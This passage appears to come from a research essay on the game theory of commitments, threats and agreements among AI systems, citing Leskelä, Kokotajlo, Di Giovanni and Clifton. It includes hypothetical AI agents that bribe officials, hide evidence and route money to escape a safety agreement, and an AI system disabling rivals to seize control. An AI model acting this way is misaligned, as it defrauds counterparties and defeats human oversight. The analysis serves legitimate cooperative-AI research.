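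Human enemies have formed such expectations around obvious limits, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI system may have no cities or civilians, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's. Retaliation in a repeated game faces the same difficulty, because it is clearest when each side can do to the other what the other did to it. Goldstein mentions Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing "price lists" for attacks, which in this case could match each human city with a particular cluster of computers.

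Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, but it is milder than the others. Once each side expects the other to show restraint, neither gains by breaking the limit, so they need a shared expectation rather than a binding device. Two AI systems might find it easier to agree on limits than an AI system and humanity would, because they would have more similar things to protect. This similarity would not help if one were growing stronger much faster than the other.

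### Agents that break the law for their principals

AI agents could also weaken agreements that people make with each other. Suppose two AI companies, X and Y, agree to take the same safety precautions instead of racing, and to share the profits from whatever they later build. Y then develops a powerful agent and instructs it to make Y's shareholders as rich as possible. The agent could earn money through businesses that Y doesn't officially own and pay it directly to the shareholders. If X sued for its share, Y might have little money to seize. The agent might also bribe officials or hide evidence.

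X can foresee this before it signs. Suppose racing is worth 40 to X and its share under the agreement is worth 60, but X gets nothing if Y's agent evades payment. Then X should sign only if it thinks the chance of payment is above two-thirds. The agreement could therefore fail even if Y's current managers were sincere, because they might be unable to show what their future agents would do.

The companies could agree to use only law-abiding advanced agents and to let a neutral inspector examine those agents confidentially. They could also instruct the agents to treat the agreement as binding, and promise that neither company would use AI in a legal dispute unless the other had access to the same system. Chan and colleagues point to work by O'Keefe and others (2025) on training agents directly to follow the law.

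This would rule out the most obvious ways to escape the agreement, but the inspector would face all the difficulties of predicting an opaque network. An agent that obeyed the law could still find a legal way to avoid paying. X and Y would also have to promise not to replace the agents after the inspection. The method therefore makes an agreement more credible only to the extent that other methods can show what an agent will do and keep the agent unchanged.

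### Whether enforcement requires a dominant power

A stronger enforcer might restrain the most powerful AI systems if courts cannot, but one that could make every system keep every promise would dominate the rest, and the setting would no longer be multipolar. Others would also need a reason to believe the enforcer's own promises, and nobody could punish it for breaking them.

Many promises need much less than this. An enforcer only has to make a particular breach unprofitable. If B would gain 4 by betraying A, a court that B could defeat only by losing 1,000 is strong enough. Today's AI companies operate within states that can seize their money and close their data centres. Several competing AI systems could rely on those states to enforce trade as long as none of the systems could overpower or corrupt the states.

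Several systems could also enforce promises together, even if none of them were dominant. Suppose each of five equally powerful systems can impose a loss of 2.5 on a promise-breaker while losing 0.5 itself. Any two could deter a breach worth 4. But each would prefer that the others do the punishing, so they would also have to punish members that failed to help. To do that, they would need to know who should have acted and who did, but in *CoopEval* the models cooperated less when they could see more of this kind of history.

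Joint enforcement is most likely to work for payments, deliveries and other promises whose breach leaves the enforcers able to punish it. It is much less reliable for a promise not to seize control. A system that expected to disable the other four before they could respond would not be deterred by the threat of punishment. It might also persuade two of them to join it by offering a share of the gains.

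## Whether threats and agreements are equally easy to commit to

A court will help a supplier commit to a delivery, but Leskelä remarks that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that bound him to kill his hostages unless someone paid. She expects that AI systems will likewise find it much more feasible to commit to cooperation than to extortion, because many ways of proving an intention need some work from the other side, such as running a network, checking a proof or helping to pay for an arbitrator. A trade partner has a reason to do this work, but the target of a threat may prefer not to learn more about the threat.

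Dafoe and colleagues suggest that most conditional commitment devices in society may need the consent of several parties, as contracts do. If AI systems come to rely on similar devices, threats will be harder to make credible, because a target has no reason to consent to being threatened.

### When a target should refuse to look

Suppose a target loses 3 by giving in to a demand, and loses 10 if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. If the target thinks the threatener will follow through with probability *p*, its expected loss from refusing is 10*p*, so it should give in only if *p* is above 0.3. If it thinks a fifth of threateners have bound themselves and the rest are bluffing, it refuses, because its expected loss is 2 rather than 3.

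The threatener now offers proof that it is bound. If looking at the proof cannot affect what the threatener has already done, the target should look. There is a 20 per cent chance that the threatener is bound, in which case the target gives in and loses 3. Otherwise the target refuses and loses nothing. Looking therefore reduces the target's expected loss from 2 to 0.6.

But threateners' decisions to bind themselves may depend on whether they expect targets to look. Suppose a threatener gains 3 if the target gives in and loses 2 by carrying out the threat. If targets always look, every threatener gains 3 by binding itself, so they all do, and a target loses 3 each time. If targets never look and always refuse, a threatener that binds itself loses 2. Only the reckless fifth, who bind themselves whatever targets do, will then do so, and the target's expected loss stays at 2.

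Suppose instead that A is a trade partner deciding whether to invest in the joint product, and also thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that B will keep its promise. The table shows how the two cases differ.

| | Target's expected payoff | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look | −2 | 4.4 |
| Looks, without affecting the other side's choice | −0.6 | 5.2 |
| Looks, and the other side binds itself as a result | −3 | 10 |

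A gains by looking in either case, and gains most if looking changes what B does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves a general version of this. Except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation that uses few enough resources can make both players better off whenever a commitment by the simulated player would leave both better off than in any Nash equilibrium. Trust games meet this condition, but the threat game does not, because the threatener's commitment harms the target.

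### Why it is hard to keep refusing

The target also has a commitment problem. Once the threatener has chosen whether to bind itself, the target can reduce its expected loss by 1.4 by looking at that choice. But threateners who foresee this will all bind themselves, so the target needs a reason not to look. It has one if looking would itself cause a loss of more than 1.4.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games where one player must pay even a small amount to observe the other's first move, the payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. They studied competition between firms, but similar reasoning applies to threats. If the target were certain that the threatener had bound itself, the target would give in without checking, so the threatener would not need to bind itself. A target that expected this would refuse, and the threatener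 would gain nothing from being able to bind itself.

This reasoning holds only if players never make mistakes. Morgan and Vardy found that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. In the example, because a fifth of threateners are reckless, it is worthwhile for targets to give up as much as 1.4 to look. Once targets look, calculating threateners have a reason to bind themselves too.

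The value of commitment also depends on what the target would learn by observing. According to Morgan, in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, commitment loses all its value if observation is costly and shows the follower only how much effort the leader made. It keeps its full value if observation instead shows how effective that effort was, provided the cost of observing is low enough. For example, a target may guess that its rival has tried to build a weapon but still want to know whether the weapon works.

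A threatener could also pay the target to look at its proof. If the target accepted 0.5 and then gave in, it would lose 2.5 overall, more than the 2 it expected to lose by ignoring all proofs. The threatener would still gain 2.5.

### Threats that need little help from the target

Leskelä makes an exception for what she calls "dumber mechanisms". Devices such as automatic retaliation systems may be too crude for complicated trade contracts, but they work well for destructive threats. If such a device is in plain sight, the target may be unable to avoid learning about it.

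Some threats also work without much proof. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four main ways to make a threat plausible. A threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. The last two work by creating doubt, which may be enough if the threatened harm is severe. In an example from *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a target has 10,000. It would keep 9,000 if it gave in, and nothing if it refused and the threatener carried out the threat. It should give in if it thinks the threatener is more than 10 per cent likely to do so.

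A threatener can lower this threshold by threatening something worse, and it doesn't have to carry out the threat if the target gives in. But someone who doubles a promised reward has to deliver twice as much if the promise succeeds.

In other cases, the victim of extortion wants to see proof. Suppose a criminal has encrypted files worth 10 to their owner and demands 3 to restore them. The owner should pay if the chance of getting the files back is above 30 per cent, so a criminal who can prove that payment will restore the files will collect more ransoms. The proof supports a promise, even though it is part of an extortion scheme. Most threats include a similar promise, because a target has little reason to give in if it expects the harm anyway.

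Hammond and colleagues describe the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use, with ransomware as an example. Similarly, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that commitment "does not carry an inherent ethical valence". If two people's AI assistants are choosing a restaurant for them, the assistant that commits first can get its user's choice and leave the other user worse off.

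Leskelä suggests that the agents who build an arbitrator could stop others from using it for extortion. The arbitrator would have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the two have equivalent payoff structures. One condition for extortion in *extortion and trade negotiations* is that carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than never making it. Suppose B says it will give its data to A's competitor unless A pays 3. This is a threat if B would lose 2 by doing so, but if the competitor would pay B 2, B is only describing its next-best deal. The arbitrator would need to know which is true, and B would have a reason to falsely claim it would profit. A ban would also not stop threateners who could prove their intentions without the arbitrator.

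### Binding oneself first

A threatener might bind itself without waiting for the target to pay attention. Leskelä considers this unwise, because a target that isn't paying attention will refuse, and the threatener will then have to carry out the threat for no gain. How unwise it is depends partly on how many targets give in. If the threatener gains 3 when a target gives in and loses 2 when it refuses, binding itself first is worthwhile on average if more than 40 per cent of targets give in. If it loses only 0.1, the threshold falls to just over 3 per cent.

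Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that this advantage could push AI systems to make commitments too early. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They threaten agents they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to bind itself before it learns what the others have done, so that the others have to adapt to its commitment. An agent counts as first if the others learn of its commitment before it learns of theirs, even if they made theirs earlier. Each agent gains by committing sooner, even though the group would do better if its members thought for longer.

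Kokotajlo's main concern is that two agents will make incompatible commitments. In his example, each binds itself to punish unfair demands, but they define fairness differently. Suppose they must divide 12 units of computing power, and the first agent can use all 12 while the second can use at most 6. The Nash bargaining solution is the division with the highest product of gains, which gives each agent 6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so the first gets 8 and the second gets 4. If the first agent insists on 8 and the second on 6, their demands total 14, and each is bound to punish the other.

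Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem. People rarely get into such fights, but he thinks AI systems could make devastating commitments more easily by altering their own code, and that some might be harder to retaliate against.

One reply is that targets can remove the reward for racing to commit first by sometimes refusing. Suppose two agents are dividing 10, and the first has bound itself to accept no less than 6. If the second agrees slightly less than five-sixths of the time, the first averages slightly less than 5, so it would have done better to ask for half. Under this policy, the second agent averages about 3.3 instead of the 4 it could get by always agreeing. The policy discourages only agents that take it into account before they bind themselves.

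The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit, because they can avoid simulating others until they have thought carefully and made their own commitments. The post also proposes mild penalties for overlapping demands, so that a small disagreement does not end in disaster. For example, if two agents each claim 51 per cent of a pie, each gets 47 per cent.

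The author later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception and give in to any threatener that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. Giving in would not encourage such a threatener, since it had already made its choice. The target faced the same temptation when looking would have reduced its expected loss from 2 to 0.6. But if many agents make this exception, agents that bind themselves in ignorance do best, which may start the race again.

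### Revealing information safely

Even a willing trade partner may avoid giving a proof that reveals too much, such as the lowest price it would accept. *From Design to Disclosure (2024)* shows that being able to disclose evidence can leave an agent worse off.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which this danger leads to war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 has a 70 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak. Country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, so it offers 20. If the army is strong, Country 2 fights because it can expect 60 from a war, while Country 1 can expect only 20.

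Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also find a weak point. Suppose Country 2 would lose another 15 if it were attacked there. Even if Country 1 offered 60 after the inspection, Country 2 would end up with 45, so it refuses the inspection and fights.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that each country use a commitment device that reads the other's device before revealing anything. Country 2's device discloses the country's strength and weak point only if Country 1's device will accept an agreed division and not exploit the weak point. If Country 2's army is strong, they might agree on 70 for Country 2 and 30 for Country 1, which is better for both than war.

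Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any outcome the players could jointly bring about, provided that each player expects at least what it would get if the others punished it while hiding their own information. This includes every efficient outcome, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The proof assumes that the devices are binding and can recognise each other, that players can withhold information but not falsify it, and that they share a trustworthy source of random numbers. Di Giovanni and Clifton state that no present AI system or human institution has the transparency and commitment ability this requires.

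They also extend Oesterheld's simulating program to cases where players have private information. Their version occasionally discloses its information unconditionally, and a dishonest player can slightly exploit this.

A program's code might contain the secrets the program is supposed to protect, so Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, much like the enclave in which A's agent could inspect B's file. The copies can read each other's code but can report only the actions and information that the devices allow. The agents don't need an arbitrator, but they have to trust the box.

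These devices protect an agent from misuse of what it reveals, but not from a bad bargain. The folk theorem for these devices, like the one for programs that read each other's code, allows very unequal divisions. It also relies on punishing any player that deviates, so even a peaceful agreement of this kind depends on a credible threat.

### When each side is right

Leskelä's asymmetry depends on four conditions.

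| | Favours agreements over threats | Helps threats |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Checking costs the target more than it expects to save | Checking is cheap, or the threatener pays for it |
| Observability | The target can avoid seeing the proof | The device is in plain sight, or slight evidence is enough |
| Order of moves | The threatener learns whether targets look before it binds itself | The threatener binds itself first |
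| Cost of carrying out the threat | High compared with the gain from success | Low compared with the gain from success |

All four can favour agreements when a threat is complicated and its target would need a difficult analysis of the threatener's network to believe it. They are much less likely to favour agreements when an agent can build a simple weapon in the open and use it without losing much. Easier verification would help A and B trade, but it would also remove one of the target's reasons not to examine the threatener's network. Targets would then depend more on being able to commit to ignoring threats, and on threateners learning of that commitment before they bind themselves.
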